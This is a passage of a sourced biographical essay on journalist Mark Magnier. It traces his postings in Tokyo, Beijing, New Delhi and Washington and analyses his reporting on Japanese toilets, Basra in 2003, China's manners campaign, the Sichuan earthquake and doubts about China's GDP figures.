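# Mark Magnier: a career reporting on Asia and on US–China relations

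## His posts, education and awards

Mark Magnier is an American journalist who has written about Asia and its relations with the United States for about three decades. In 1994 he was covering US–Japan trade for the Journal of Commerce, an American business newspaper that reported heavily on shipping. He then reported from Tokyo, Beijing and New Delhi for the Los Angeles Times, and in early 2014 he moved to The Wall Street Journal to cover China's economy from Beijing. After an academic year at the University of Michigan, he joined the South China Morning Post, an English-language daily in Hong Kong, as its US correspondent in Washington. He was still writing for it in May 2026, when he, Frontado and colleagues reported on President Donald Trump's summit in Beijing with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

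Nobody seems to have written a full account of Magnier's career. The dates come from notices that his employers and hosts published as he moved, and from a few old articles under his name. The most informative notice is the Los Angeles Times' *New assignments in New Delhi, Beijing, Mexico City bureaus*, a staff memo of December 2008 by Bruce Wallace, then the paper's foreign editor. Roush (2019), in *Magnier hired to be U.S. correspondent for South China Morning Post*, announced his move to Washington and summarized his earlier jobs. The source for his year in Michigan is the University of Michigan's *U-M names Knight-Wallace Journalism Fellows* (2017). The Alaska World Affairs Council, which hosted him as a speaker in March 2021, published a short biography that helps with the early years, and the online archive of the Journal of Commerce has his work from 1994.

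### The posts and their dates

| Dates | Employer and city | Job | Source for the dates | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June 1994 to at least October 1994 | Journal of Commerce; city unknown | Reporter on US–Japan trade | Bylines in the Journal of Commerce | Approximate at both ends |
| About 1997 or earlier to about 2003 | Los Angeles Times, Tokyo | Business correspondent at first | Alaska World Affairs Council; Los Angeles Times | Approximate, by inference |
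| About 2003 to December 2008 | Los Angeles Times, Beijing | Bureau chief | Los Angeles Times | Start approximate; end good to within weeks |
| Around the end of 2008 to about early 2014 | Los Angeles Times, New Delhi | Correspondent; bureau chief according to Roush | Los Angeles Times; Roush | Start good to within weeks; end approximate |
| Early 2014 to 2017 | The Wall Street Journal, Beijing | Economics team leader; China economics editor | Roush; University of Michigan | Start lacks a month; end inferred from the fellowship |
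| 2017–18 academic year | University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | Knight-Wallace Fellow | University of Michigan | Firm |
| April 2019 to at least May 2026 | South China Morning Post, Washington | US correspondent | Roush; Magnier and colleagues | Month of hiring notice firm; first day unknown |

The start of Magnier's Tokyo posting is the least certain date here. Wallace wrote that he joined the Los Angeles Times there from the Journal of Commerce, but gave no year. The Alaska World Affairs Council biography says he spent "more than two decades" in Beijing, Tokyo and New Delhi with the Los Angeles Times and The Wall Street Journal. If that period ended when he left for Michigan in 2017, it began by 1997. The 1994 bylines make a move before October of that year unlikely. So if the biography is accurate, he probably changed papers between late 1994 and 1997. Speaker biographies do round up, though,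 and this one may include some time with his earlier employer.

The start of the Beijing posting is better documented. In December 2008 Wallace credited Magnier with "five years of leading our sparkling China coverage", so the posting began in late 2003, give or take some months. The end of the New Delhi posting is less certain. The table's date is based on Roush, who dates Magnier's start at the Journal to early 2014, and on the assumption that he went more or less straight from one paper to the other.

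Magnier has no documented post for roughly a year between his Michigan fellowship and the South China Morning Post. The fellowship year lasts eight months, so his ended in the first half of 2018, but Roush's hiring notice is dated April 11, 2019. Roush describes the fellowship as the last thing Magnier did before joining the newspaper.

### Correspondent, bureau chief, editor

A foreign correspondent lives abroad and covers a country or region for readers elsewhere. Some write about whatever happens there, while others have a beat, a subject or institution they follow continuously. David Pierson, who joined the Los Angeles Times bureau in Beijing a few months after Magnier left it, had a beat. The newspaper's *David Pierson joins Beijing bureau* (2009) introduced him as a member of the Business section who would cover business and economic issues. Magnier also had a beat in his first job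 in Tokyo.

A bureau chief leads a news organisation's office in a foreign city, usually while still reporting. How much they manage depends on the size of the office. Charles Hutzler "oversaw large teams of reporters" as China bureau chief for both The Wall Street Journal and the Associated Press, according to ChinaFile, an online magazine about China. In an office with one or two correspondents, the title may mean little more than seniority.

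Editors direct and revise other people's articles, and their ranks vary widely. Wallace, as foreign editor, announced postings in India, China and Mexico in a single memo. The Asia business editor at The New York Times oversees business, economics and technology coverage for the region, as Talking Biz News reported when Dai Wakabayashi got the job. Other editors cover much narrower areas.

Magnier's job at The Wall Street Journal was relatively narrow. The University of Michigan called him China economics editor in 2017, and two years later Roush gave his title as "economics team leader". These could be successive titles or two names for one job, but either way he was responsible only for coverage of China's economy. The Journal had a separate China news editor in Beijing, Carlos Tejada, from 2011 until The New York Times hired him at the start of 2016, as Roush (2016) recorded in *NY Times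 names Asia business editor*. Nobody has said publicly how many reporters Magnier had on his team.

His rank at the Los Angeles Times is less clear. Roush calls him bureau chief in all three cities, but Wallace, in a memo, confirms the title only for Beijing. Wallace writes that Magnier arrived in Tokyo "to cover business" and calls him a reporter when describing the New Delhi move, while giving his colleague Tracy Wilkinson the title of bureau chief in Mexico City in the same passage.

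The two accounts are probably compatible. Magnier could have arrived in Tokyo as a business correspondent and later become bureau chief. Wallace also didn't call Peter Spiegel bureau chief when Spiegel was taking over from Magnier in Beijing, where Magnier had certainly been chief, so the missing title for New Delhi proves little.

The claim that Magnier was bureau chief in Tokyo and New Delhi rests on one line in Roush's hiring notice, which may well have come from Magnier or his new employer. The notice and the Alaska World Affairs Council biography both describe him camping under the bridges of "Saddam Hussain", with the same unusual spelling, and sleeping in abandoned nunneries in East Timor. Both writers most likely worked from a common biography, so their agreement adds little evidence. His post as Beijing bureau chief is well established, and the other two are plausible.

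### Reporter and columnist

Magnier works in Washington as a reporter, conveying what other people did, said and concluded and telling readers who they are, rather than giving his own signed judgement as a columnist would.

The article Magnier and colleagues wrote on the May 2026 summit opens with the verdict that China's hosting was flawless but the summit produced "disappointing concrete achievements". They attributed that verdict to analysts, industry trade groups and former US officials, and followed it with a quotation calling the economic results far below expectations. A columnist could have made the same judgment without attributing it to anyone. Magnier's article on a House of Representatives hearing on the United Nations also opens with an attributed judgment, the witnesses' warning that an American withdrawal would let China expand its influence.

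A reporter still shapes an article when he attributes its opinions to sources, because he chooses whom to call and whose answer to put first. Another reporter with the same notes might lead with a more optimistic source. But a pessimistic sentence about the summit under Magnier's byline is weak evidence of his own view.

Magnier's public talks are a better source for his own views than his news articles, because he can speak for himself when he answers questions. In March 2021 he was in Anchorage to cover the first in-person meeting between the Biden administration and senior Chinese officials, and the Alaska World Affairs Council booked him to discuss US–China relations and take questions from Alaskans.

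### The Journal of Commerce and his education

Little record survives of Magnier's career before the Los Angeles Times. In early June 1994 the Journal of Commerce, a newspaper for people with cargo or money at stake, ran his report on telecommunications talks with Japan. In it, Jeffrey Garten, an undersecretary at the US Commerce Department, expressed "considerable hope". Nearby stories in the archive cover a price war among shipping lines carrying American hay to the Far East, a forecast for Indonesian cocoa, and the cost of benzene.

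By early October the two governments had reached trade agreements, and Magnier wrote in the Journal of Commerce that they had begun "a new chapter in their relations". Currency traders were less sure, and the dollar slipped back after rising to 100 yen on the news, according to a wire report.

A general newspaper looking for someone to cover business in Tokyo would understandably want the writer of these two articles. The archive listings give no dateline for either, and a reporter could follow US–Japan trade talks from Washington or New York as well as from Tokyo, so it is unclear where he wrote them. The earliest byline found is from June 1994, but he may have joined the paper years before, and may have worked somewhere else first.

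No author page, fellowship profile, alumni notice or biography found so far names a university degree for Magnier, but that is weak evidence about whether he has one. Wallace's memo mentions no degree for him or for Wilkinson, who had been a correspondent for 16 years. It does list a bachelor's from the University of Pennsylvania and a master's from the London School of Economics for Spiegel, who was new to the foreign staff and needed introducing. Knight-Wallace Fellows at the University of Michigan, where Magnier spent a year, pursue their own study plans and attend seminars, and the university's announcement mentions no qualification at the end.

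### Awards

The only competitive honour that names Magnier is the Knight-Wallace fellowship, an academic year of study for working journalists. He was one of 19 fellows in the 2017–18 class, 12 of them American. The selection committee was made up of outside journalists, fellowship staff and two University of Michigan professors. The university did not say how many people applied, so the acceptance rate is unknown. The fellowship pays for time to study rather than rewarding published work as a prize does, though a good record presumably helps an applicant get in.

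Magnier has no known journalism prizes. The South China Morning Post's published award lists for 2021 and 2023 do not include him. In the Los Angeles Times memo, Wallace mentioned a British Press Award for Spiegel and a George Polk award for Wilkinson, but no prize for Magnier, even though he praised Magnier's feature writing and his reporting from the 2008 Sichuan earthquake warmly and at some length. This hints that Magnier had won no prizes up to 2008. It is stronger evidence than the lack of any mention of degrees, because the staff knew Wilkinson as well as they knew Magnier and Wallace still listed her award. A memo is still limited evidence, and this one has no bearing on Magnier's five or so years in New Delhi or anything later.

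Two of Magnier's employers won prizes that could be mistakenly attributed to him. A Los Angeles Times team won the Overseas Press Club's 2006 Malcolm Forbes award for reporting on remittances, the money that migrants send home. Magnier was running the paper's Beijing bureau at the time, but the memo lists only Wilkinson on the team. The Wall Street Journal's China bureau won a 2018 Gerald Loeb award, an American prize for business journalism, for its coverage of China's surveillance state. ChinaFile credits Hutzler with helping to oversee that work. Magnier was an editor in that bureau until 2017, but nothing found so far connects him with the award.

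## Reporting from Tokyo, Beijing and New Delhi for the Los Angeles Times

In his Los Angeles Times memo of December 2008, Bruce Wallace singled out Magnier's reporting from disasters and his Column Ones, long feature stories that run in a front-page slot of that name. Wallace wrote that Magnier "soon became a master of the Column One" in Tokyo and kept up a reputation for "spirited and humorous" ones in Beijing. Editors are generous when they announce a colleague's move, so these compliments are weak evidence of quality. The memo's examples are more useful because they show which of Magnier's articles his editor still remembered, in one case three years later.

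Wallace also credited Magnier with covering China's economic boom and the upheaval that came with it, explaining the obscure parts of Chinese politics, and writing about people in conflict with the state. Wallace gave no examples.

### Tokyo

Magnier's first assignment in Tokyo was business. *Japan Is Flush With Obsession*, his humorous December 1999 feature on toilets for the Los Angeles Times, is also a business story. Japanese manufacturers had sold many expensive toilets at home and wanted to sell them abroad. Toto, the market leader, had set the standard in the 1980s with the Washlet, which washes the user with warm water and then blows them dry. Nearly 20 years later, about 30% of Japanese homes had a toilet of this kind. Americans and Europeans showed little interest, and some models cost $4,000.

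Scientists at the Tokyo research centre of Matsushita, the electronics company, told Magnier they were developing a toilet that would test urine for glucose, kidney disease and eventually cancer, so that doctors could follow the results daily. Toto was aiming at Japan's growing number of old people, and its most complicated model had armrests and a device to help them stand up. Toto needed a new success because its early machines were wearing out and four had caught fire.

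Magnier gave at least as much space to people who study or collect toilets as to people who make them. He asked why Japan cared so much about toilets and got three answers. An academic at Aomori University pointed to the importance of cleanliness in Shinto. A researcher at the Life Design Institute thought the toilet was one of the few places in a crowded country where people could be alone for a few minutes. A proctologist attributed the interest to constipation and a low-fibre diet. Magnier didn't choose between them. His next paragraph begins "Whatever the reason" and returns to the money, which keeps the article moving but leaves the question unanswered.

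*From Night Soil to Washlet* (2016), an academic history of Japanese toilets, can be used to check some of Magnier's facts. Its opening lines quote his article as a record of how little foreigners cared for Japanese toilets in 1999. By 2015 foreigners had grown to like them, and heated seats were the third most popular purchase among Chinese tourists visiting Japan for the Lunar New Year.

The history supports one of the feature's odder claims, that dealers once paid more for human waste from rich households because their better diet made better fertilizer. In the Edo period (1603–1868), waste from the houses of feudal lords was among the most expensive, and waste from prisons was the cheapest. The history also supports Magnier's point that the modern Japanese toilet owes much to the West.

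His statement that Japanese toilets were variations on a hole in the ground for most of the country's history is less accurate. The palace at Fujiwara, the capital from 694 to 710, had toilets over a ditch of running water, and Akita Castle, built in 733, had toilets that people flushed by hand. Ordinary people didn't live in palaces or castles, so his statement was more a simplification than an error.

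### East Timor, Israel and Iraq

The newspaper also sent Magnier far from Japan. Roush mentions East Timor and suicide bombings in Israel, and the Alaska World Affairs Council biography adds Gaza and the West Bank, but neither dates these trips. East Timor's worst recent violence followed its 1999 vote for independence, and the bombing campaign in Israel peaked in the early 2000s. Both periods fit his Tokyo years, but East Timor had another crisis in 2006, when he was in Beijing.

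Magnier was in Iraq within weeks of the American-led invasion of March 2003. In *Looters Take to the Streets* (Magnier, 2003), he reported from Basra, Iraq's second-largest city, on the Monday when British paratroopers entered it on foot. Arab News, a Saudi newspaper, reprinted the dispatch under his name on April 9, 2003. The Alaska biography refers to the "2004 Iraq War", which is the wrong year for the invasion. He may have gone back in 2004, but nothing found so far shows that he did.

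Basra was in chaos. At the Sheraton hotel, looters carefully unscrewed the light bulbs around the bathroom mirrors before smashing the mirrors with clubs. An unemployed 20-year-old was pushing a handcart of 13 green chairs, which he said he had taken from the university's economics department and planned to sell. British soldiers showed Magnier a theatre full of explosives and mortar rounds. The fighters had left behind a half-eaten meal, a chicken and four live rabbits, and an officer worked out that they had been eating a rabbit a day.

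Residents blamed the British and Americans for destroying one order without replacing it. An oil worker told Magnier that a single tank would have saved the university. Captain Richard Clare, a British officer, replied in effect that the war was still going on and that his troops couldn't guard every building. Magnier also went to a hospital where surgeons had worked for 19 days without a break. There, a man whose son had been shot in the head asked him to tell the British to send someone who could save the boy.

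Magnier made one prediction in his own voice, calling Basra "a cautionary tale" of what could happen in Baghdad when central authority gave way. He was right, and within days looters were stripping government buildings in the capital. He also saw little sign of killing between religious or tribal groups, despite forecasts that old rivalries would flare up. That was a fair report of one day in April 2003, but three years later Iraq was in a sectarian civil war.

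### Beijing and the campaign for good manners

Magnier took over in Beijing later that year. Wallace remembered a feature from this posting, *China Changes Coarse*, published in September 2005, about the government's attempt to teach people manners before the 2008 Olympics. China Digital Times (2005), a website that collects news about China, reposted the article's opening that month and credited it to the Los Angeles Times.

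The authorities ran the campaign through television courses, slogans on village walls and contests between neighbourhoods, and Beijing was training more than 100,000 workers in habits such as smiling and wearing socks to work. Magnier traced the official worry to two recent embarrassments. In April 2005 referees at a world snooker tournament had repeatedly told off the crowd for noise and ringing phones. In July spectators at a basketball game against Puerto Rico had thrown objects and shouted insults after an opponent fouled a Chinese player. Spitting came top in many local surveys of bad habits and had persisted despite a campaign linking it to SARS. When Magnier asked a Beijing man who was spitting for his opinion of the campaign, the man swore at him, told him to mind his own business and stomped off.

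His explanation was mostly historical. After the Communists took power in 1949, and above all during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, they treated refinement as a weapon of the ruling class. Calling someone *dalaocu*, a big, rude guy, became a compliment. The playwright Guo Shixing told Magnier that the attack on civility had also destroyed trust between people.

The article reports several criticisms of the campaign. Some critics said Beijing launched so many campaigns that people had stopped listening. Others wanted the government to deal with morality before table manners. Peng Lin, a historian and expert on Confucius, objected that China was copying Western etiquette to impress foreigners while neglecting its own traditions of filial duty and modesty. Ge Chenhong, a professor who advised the government, partly agreed. She said stronger values were the real goal, but nobody could teach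 people to be moral in a 15-second television spot.

Magnier's choice of sources is open to criticism, because three of the people he cited on bad manners in China profited from the problem. Zhu Wei managed a maid agency that used British butlers to train its staff, Yue-sai Kan had written an etiquette guide, and June Yamada ran a "school of elegance" in Shanghai and had written an etiquette bestseller. Magnier told readers what each of them did for a living, so they could allow for it, but he never pointed out the conflict of interest. He was better on the absurdity of some official targets. The authorities wanted to phase out *kaidangku*, the open-crotch trousers that small children wear, and he found a mother who couldn't see what they had to do with the Olympics and thought officials should worry about spitting.

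Magnier built the article much like the one on toilets. Both open with jokes about a national habit, turn to experts who explain it, then to history and to companies with money at stake, and end with a joke. The company here was the online marketplace Alibaba, which had trained more than 5,000 Chinese firms in basics such as answering politely and not cheating customers. A foreigner making fun of a whole country's bathrooms or manners can easily sound superior. Magnier reduced that risk by leaving much of the harshest criticism to the Chinese and Japanese people he quoted, and by including Kan's wish that New York's city government would try the same thing.

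He made many trips from Beijing, including to Taiwan and North Korea. According to Wallace's memo, he went to Sri Lanka after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004.

### The Sichuan earthquake

A magnitude 7.9 earthquake struck Sichuan province, in south-western China, on the afternoon of Monday, May 12, 2008. Magnier described his journey there in a first-person article that China Digital Times excerpted. He raced to the airport, got a seat on a full plane, landed in Chongqing and drove all night to a school that had collapsed on 900 students. He arrived in time for his deadline. The time difference must have helped, because it was still Monday evening in Los Angeles when it was Tuesday morning in Sichuan.

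Magnier reported from Juyuan Middle School in Dujiangyan, a city near the epicentre, in the Los Angeles Times' *A gantlet of grief at school*. The Honolulu Advertiser ran the same account under his byline as *'Most everyone is losing an only child'* (Magnier, 2008). Soldiers ran out of the ruins carrying bodies on doors, along a path that security officers kept clear by locking arms against a crowd of parents. Under shelters made of sticks and plastic sheeting, families tried to identify dozens of dead children, some by their shoes.

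Magnier quoted only two people. Yang Xianhui, a 43-year-old farmer, was trying to see whether his niece was among the children coming out. Wang Hong, 41, had been there since Monday afternoon. She already knew that her 15-year-old nephew was dead and was waiting for news of her niece. In some classes of 75, only two or three students had survived. People in the crowd told Magnier that the builders might have done poor work, since the classrooms seemed to have fallen while the dormitories and teachers' offices had not. He included these suspicions in his first report, and shoddy school construction later became one of the most bitter political issues of the earthquake.

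The article opens by contrasting Monday afternoon, when some of the children pulled out were still alive, with Tuesday morning, when almost all were dead. Magnier saw only Tuesday's scene himself. On Monday afternoon he was in Beijing or on his way, so somebody at the school must have told him about it, but he doesn't say who. He was more exact that day on NPR, in *'Times' Reporter in China* (2008). He said that at one collapsed school about 20 percent of the people rescuers pulled out on Monday were alive, and that on Tuesday they found almost no survivors. He also described a badly damaged hospital whose patients had spent the night in its courtyard in the cold.

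### How the feature and the disaster report differ

The school report is roughly a third as long as the article on manners and draws on different kinds of sources. For the manners article, Magnier interviewed nine named people, mostly for their explanations, including two professors of ethics or history, a sociologist, a playwright, authors and business people. He could also look for people who disagreed with each other. At the school, he had two relatives of missing children and whatever he could see and overhear. The school report includes no official or engineer, and he probably had no time to find one.

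A report from a crisis can include more voices than the one from Dujiangyan. Magnier named seven people in his Basra dispatch, including soldiers, a looter and a surgeon. But all seven described what was in front of them, as the two relatives in Dujiangyan did.

The pace also differs. *China Changes Coarse* moves from snooker to Chairman Mao's trousers to a watch shop in Shanghai, and the paper could have held it for a week with little loss. The school report stays in one muddy yard, covers less than a day, and is mostly in the present tense. Much of it would have been out of date by the following morning.

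The articles differ because they had different purposes. The feature was meant to explain why a government was trying to change the habits of a billion people and whether it was likely to work, so it needed historians and critics. In the school report, Magnier was telling readers across the Pacific what had happened while the facts were still coming in, so he could reasonably leave the question of bad construction unanswered as long as he made clear who was asking it. Readers would have expected him to answer it in a feature written months later.

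He stayed on the story for about two weeks. Wallace remembered a dispatch about a husband's grief as rescuers uncovered his wife's body in the rubble of their home. In the first-person article, from the town of Beichuan, Magnier described how the earthquake had affected him, a rare case of his writing about his own feelings in print. He wrote that images came back to him like slides from an old projector, including one of a dead security guard with the keys still on his belt, five days after the earthquake. More than 67,000 people had died by then, and he admitted that he found the randomness hard to absorb.

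On May 22, 2008, Magnier was a guest on To the Point's *China, the Earthquake, and Freedom of Speech* with Orville Schell, a China specialist at the Asia Society. The programme was produced by KCRW, a California radio station. According to KCRW's summary, *Political Aftershocks of the Earthquake in China*, the United Nations had praised China's unusual openness since the earthquake, but the authorities seemed to be restricting news coverage again. The programme's question was whether an authoritarian government could survive the free flow of information. The summary doesn't give either guest's answer.

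### New Delhi

Magnier moved to New Delhi around the end of 2008 to replace Henry Chu, who had left for London in September. In a memo written before Magnier started, Wallace said the newspaper hoped he would report on "India's remarkable transformation", which sounds like the Indian version of the boom he had covered in China. The memo appeared weeks after gunmen killed more than 160 people in Mumbai, so Magnier was bound to cover security too.

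Magnier probably did some of his crisis reporting while based in New Delhi. Roush says he covered suicide bombings in Pakistan and Afghanistan, and New Delhi was the closest of his three bases to both countries. But the biographies don't date this work, and he may have done some of it from Tokyo, where he was based in 2001, when American newspapers were already sending correspondents from all over the world to Afghanistan.

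Magnier returned to the subject of Japan after an earthquake and tsunami on March 11, 2011, knocked out the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. He discussed the accident on To the Point with Matt Wald of The New York Times and Peter Ford of The Christian Science Monitor. In *Radiation Fears Spread as Efforts to Cool Reactors in Japan Fail*, Olney (2014) introduced the segment by describing attempts to use helicopters and water cannons to cool spent fuel that was exposed to the air. American and Japanese officials disagreed about how much radiation was escaping, and the Pentagon was sending experts. It isn't clear what Magnier said or whether he was speaking from Japan or India.

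That segment is dated May 12, 2014, but it must have aired earlier. Its introduction treats Japanese helicopters dropping water on the reactors as the day's news, and that happened in mid-March 2011. The station also billed Magnier as a Los Angeles Times journalist, and by May 2014 he had left the newspaper and was back in Beijing. *Mark Magnier*, KCRW's profile page, lists him as a Los Angeles Times bureau chief without naming a city. The page covers both of his appearances, so the title may have carried over from 2008 and doesn't show whether he was bureau chief in New Delhi.

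## Covering China's economy for The Wall Street Journal

Magnier joined The Wall Street Journal in early 2014 and covered a single subject there rather than a whole country. *China's Soft Power* (2018), an event notice from Wallace House, which runs the Knight-Wallace fellowships, says he oversaw coverage of China's economy and its "seismic impact" on Chinese society and the rest of the world. The description is broad for an economics job, but it leaves out most of what he had written about in his earlier Beijing posting.

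A general China bureau covers far more than the economy. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Jonathan Cheng*, a profile of a later China bureau chief at the Journal, lists his responsibilities as politics, economics, business, technology and society. Cheng had about two dozen correspondents and researchers in six cities. Magnier's job was closer to that of Lingling Wei. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Lingling Wei*, a biography, says she led the Journal's Beijing team covering China's economy and economic policy. Wei kept the title of reporter and continued to write major stories while leading the team. Magnier also continued to write, but his bylines show only part of his work, because choosing stories and revising other people's drafts leaves little public record.

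La Nación, an Argentine newspaper, lists the headlines of Spanish versions of 14 of his Journal stories, without dates. Several are about slower growth, two are about doubts over Chinese figures, and others are about the stock-market rescue and state-owned companies. Editors usually write headlines, and these were also translated, so the list is a better guide to his subjects than to his arguments. An article he wrote in January 2016 touches on all four subjects and gives much more detail than the headlines.

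### The "new normal"

By 2015, China's leaders were presenting slower growth as a deliberate shift to a healthier pace. Xi Jinping and the premier, Li Keqiang, had argued for over a year that a "new normal" of about 7% was more sustainable than the earlier rates of at least 8%, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's GDP Drives Economic Debate*.

Magnier's January 2016 article, *China Data Augur More Weakness*, which Fox Business carried from Dow Jones Newswires, gives that account little support. He wrote it just before the government released its 2015 figures. Growth had been slowing since 2011. It was 7.3% in 2014, and Li had now put it at "nearly 7%" for 2015. Economists told Magnier that the usual remedies of infrastructure spending, easy credit and exports were losing their effect. Alex Wolf of Standard Life Investments said the slowdown "continues to be sharper than they think", which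 is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials had planned the slowdown.

The article also reported that consumption was holding up, especially of services and online purchases, and that service companies had absorbed people who lost factory jobs. Magnier quoted Guo Xiaogang, a 32-year-old who delivered parcels by electric cart for an online store in Beijing. Guo had fewer parcels to deliver and was struggling to make a decent wage, even though he worked in one of the stronger parts of the economy. He is a well-chosen example but poor evidence of weak demand, because he blamed competition. He could have had fewer parcels simply because more companies were sharing the same total.

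Exports were unlikely to help. They had fallen from 34.9% of the economy in 2007 to 22.6% in 2014, and China's trading partners were filing complaints about cheap Chinese steel and glass. An official at a metal-wire exporter in Tianjin told Magnier that without more government protection from such complaints, her company might have to cut or stop production.

### Why economists doubted the growth figure

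China's government reported 7% growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, for the first quarter of 2015. That April, Magnier wrote *China's True Growth Is a Mystery; Economists Weigh the Clues*. La Nación's "Estadísticas chinas, una caja negra" ("Chinese statistics, a black box") may be the Spanish version. Equitable Growth, a research group in Washington, recommended the article in a *Must-Read* (2015) that reproduced its main points. Citibank thought true growth could be below 6%, Capital Economics estimated 4.9%, and Lombard Street Research estimated 3.8%.

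The official figures were suspiciously smooth, which was one reason to doubt them. The government again reported growth of exactly 7.0% for the second quarter, though few analysts had expected growth to hold up, according to China-US Focus' *Is China's Economy Slowing Fast?* (2015). The annual results also kept landing close to the government's targets. An economy that size could grow steadily for a while, but steady growth would be odd while its factories and building sites were in trouble.

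Officials also had a motive to exaggerate. Mark Williams of Capital Economics said in a radio report carried by WHQR (2015) that local officials are judged on how well their province does, which encourages people at every level to inflate the numbers. If he is right, the government has no secret set of accurate accounts, and even its leaders don't know the true figure.

Prices were another possible source of error, even if nobody lied. To calculate real growth, statisticians measure how much the money value of output has grown, then remove the effect of price changes with an index called the GDP deflator. If output rises 6% in money terms and the deflator shows prices falling by 1%, real growth is calculated as about 7%. If prices actually rose by 1%, real growth was only about 5%. Capital Economics and the Conference Board, an American research group, argued that China's deflator was understating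 inflation in this way. The Chinese State Council's *Expert explains why 7% growth rate of Chinese economy reliable* (2015) presented this criticism and an expert's response.

Magnier's article also pointed to the gap between GDP growth and other measures of activity, including industrial production, electricity use, profits and property investment. China-US Focus gave these figures for the first half of 2015:

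| Measure | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|
| GDP (official) | +7.0% |
| Services (official) | +8.4% |
| Industrial output (official) | +6.3% |
| Electricity consumption | +0.7% |
| Steel production | −1.3% |
| Trade volume | −6.9% |
| Rail freight | −10.1% |
| Construction starts, by area | −15.8% |

### What economists used instead

The best-known substitute came from Li Keqiang. Years before he became premier, when he ran the Communist Party in Liaoning province, he told American diplomats that GDP figures were "man-made". He said he watched electricity consumption, rail cargo and bank loans, and that everything else was "for reference only", according to a leaked American cable quoted by the Khaleej Times. Magnier's January article quotes Li's "nearly 7%" figure without mentioning this history, which would have helped readers judge it.

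Fortune (2015) reported that Capital Economics had built a similar index. Figures from power stations and railways are harder to exaggerate than GDP because they measure physical quantities. An index that combines several measures is also less likely to be wrong than any single measure.

The obvious weakness of these indexes is that they mostly measure heavy industry. A bank or an online shop can grow a lot without sending anything by rail. By the second quarter of 2015, services made up 49.5% of China's economy and industry 43.7%. Nicholas Lardy, an American specialist on the Chinese economy, said the relationship between industrial growth and GDP growth had "completely broken down".

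Lardy's point explains how GDP could grow much faster than rail freight, but it doesn't explain the official figure for industry. Factories need electricity and transport, yet the government said industrial output had risen 6.3% while electricity use barely grew and freight fell sharply. A shift towards lighter industry might account for some of the difference, but it would have to be a big one.

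In *Is China Fudging its Figures?*, Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015) checked Chinese economic data against other countries' records of their exports to China from 2000 to 2014, which Chinese officials couldn't influence. China's GDP figures became much more informative after 2008, but indexes that combined several other indicators were even more informative. This partly supports the economists who used substitutes for GDP. However, the test shows only which measures rise and fall with China's imports, so it can't establish whether growth in a given year was 7% or 5%, and the data end before the quarters Magnier was writing about.

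Most forecasters still published numbers close to the official one. In a Reuters poll of mainly bank economists, forecasts for 2015 ranged from 6.5% to 7.2%, according to AJOT's *China growth probably half reported rate or less, say skeptics*. Many of them were predicting what the government would announce rather than how fast the economy was growing. Fathom, a British consultancy, had given up forecasting the official number and put true growth at 2.8%. When the Journal surveyed economists in September 2015, 96% said China's GDP estimates didn't accurately reflect the economy. Berkelmans (2016), in *China's hazy GDP numbers more confusion than conspiracy*, cited that result but thought the matter less simple, since an economist could give that answer because of bad measurement as easily as fraud.

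Magnier's word "mystery" was a good choice. The three rival estimates in his April article differ from one another by about two percentage points, so the sceptics had a stronger case against the official figure than for any replacement. He was less careful in his January article, where he wrote that "many economists" believed growth was between 4% and 6% without naming them or explaining how they arrived at that range.

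China's official growth rate for 2015 was 6.9%. Fortune (2016) reported that Capital Economics put fourth-quarter growth closer to 4.5%, while Tom Orlik, Bloomberg's chief Asia economist, found the official data broadly in line with his own tracker. Electricity generation fell 0.2% over the year, its first fall since 1968, according to the China Economic Review. Economists still disagreed in August 2025, when Fortune reported that estimates by Goldman Sachs and Citigroup matched China's official growth figure, but that the Rhodium Group, a research firm, had calculated 2.8%. Citibank had been among the doubters in Magnier's article.

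### The stock-market rescue

Shanghai's main share index peaked on June 12, 2015, and fell 25% within weeks. La Nación's headline on the government's rescue translates as "China's stock-market rescue could prove expensive". *China's Stock Market Collapse and Government's Response* (Salidjanova, 2015), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, lists what the government did. On June 27 the central bank cut interest rates. On July 4 regulators suspended new share listings, and 21 brokerages set up a fund of about $19 billion to buy shares. On July 5 regulators said the central bank would provide about $42 billion for a state agency to lend to brokerages. On July 8 regulators banned anyone who owned more than 5% of a company from selling for six months. By July 9, when prices finally rose, more than half of the companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen had halted trading in their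 own shares.

Much of the damage was to the government's reputation. Xi had promised in 2013 that markets would play a "decisive" role in the economy, but officials were now telling investors when they could sell. Magnier returned to the subject in January 2016, when share prices had lost what they had regained since the summer. Wolf told him that the idea of a government with control over markets and a long-term plan had "been a myth for way too long".

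Magnier also reported economists' estimates that frantic stock trading had added 1.5 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2015, through financial services. This helps explain how services could grow so fast while industry struggled, and makes the official statistics somewhat more credible. But brokerages were doing much less business by January, so Magnier expected them to add little to growth in 2016.

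### Debt and state-owned companies

According to another headline on La Nación's list, gradualism was diluting the ambition to reform China's state-owned companies. The story may concern the plan the government published in September 2015. BOFIT (2015), a research institute at Finland's central bank, summarized the plan as stricter state supervision instead of extensive privatisation, with the Communist Party gaining more say over who sat on company boards. The government would bring in private capital only "gradually". Mai and Ge, in *Beijing takes more conservative tack in reform of China's state firms*, reported that analysts blamed failed experiments and reluctant companies for the retreat from bolder plans of two years earlier.

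Magnier's January article describes the effects of the delay. In the first 11 months of 2015, the profits of state-owned companies fell 9.5% while their debts grew 18.2%, according to the research firm BMI. UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated China's total debt at almost 260% of annual output, up from less than 160% in 2007. Banks were rolling over many loans that borrowers couldn't repay. Zhou Hao, an economist at Commerzbank, called this "extend and pretend" and expected it to leave China short of productive investment for years.

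Klaus Baader of Société Générale told Magnier that the real difficulty was that closing the weakest companies would eliminate many jobs. Magnier explained that changing interest rates in either direction would also cause problems, since a cut would encourage people to move more money out of China and a rise would bankrupt more companies that were deep in debt.

China's debt burden was heavy, but one of Magnier's figures for it looks wrong. Citing the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, he wrote that households and companies spent the equivalent of 20% of GDP on interest. With total debt at 260% of GDP, that would mean an average interest rate of more than 7.5%, yet Salidjanova gives the benchmark lending rate in mid-2015 as 4.85%. Loans from outside the banks cost more, but the 20% probably includes repayments of principal.

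### Michigan and his departure from the Journal

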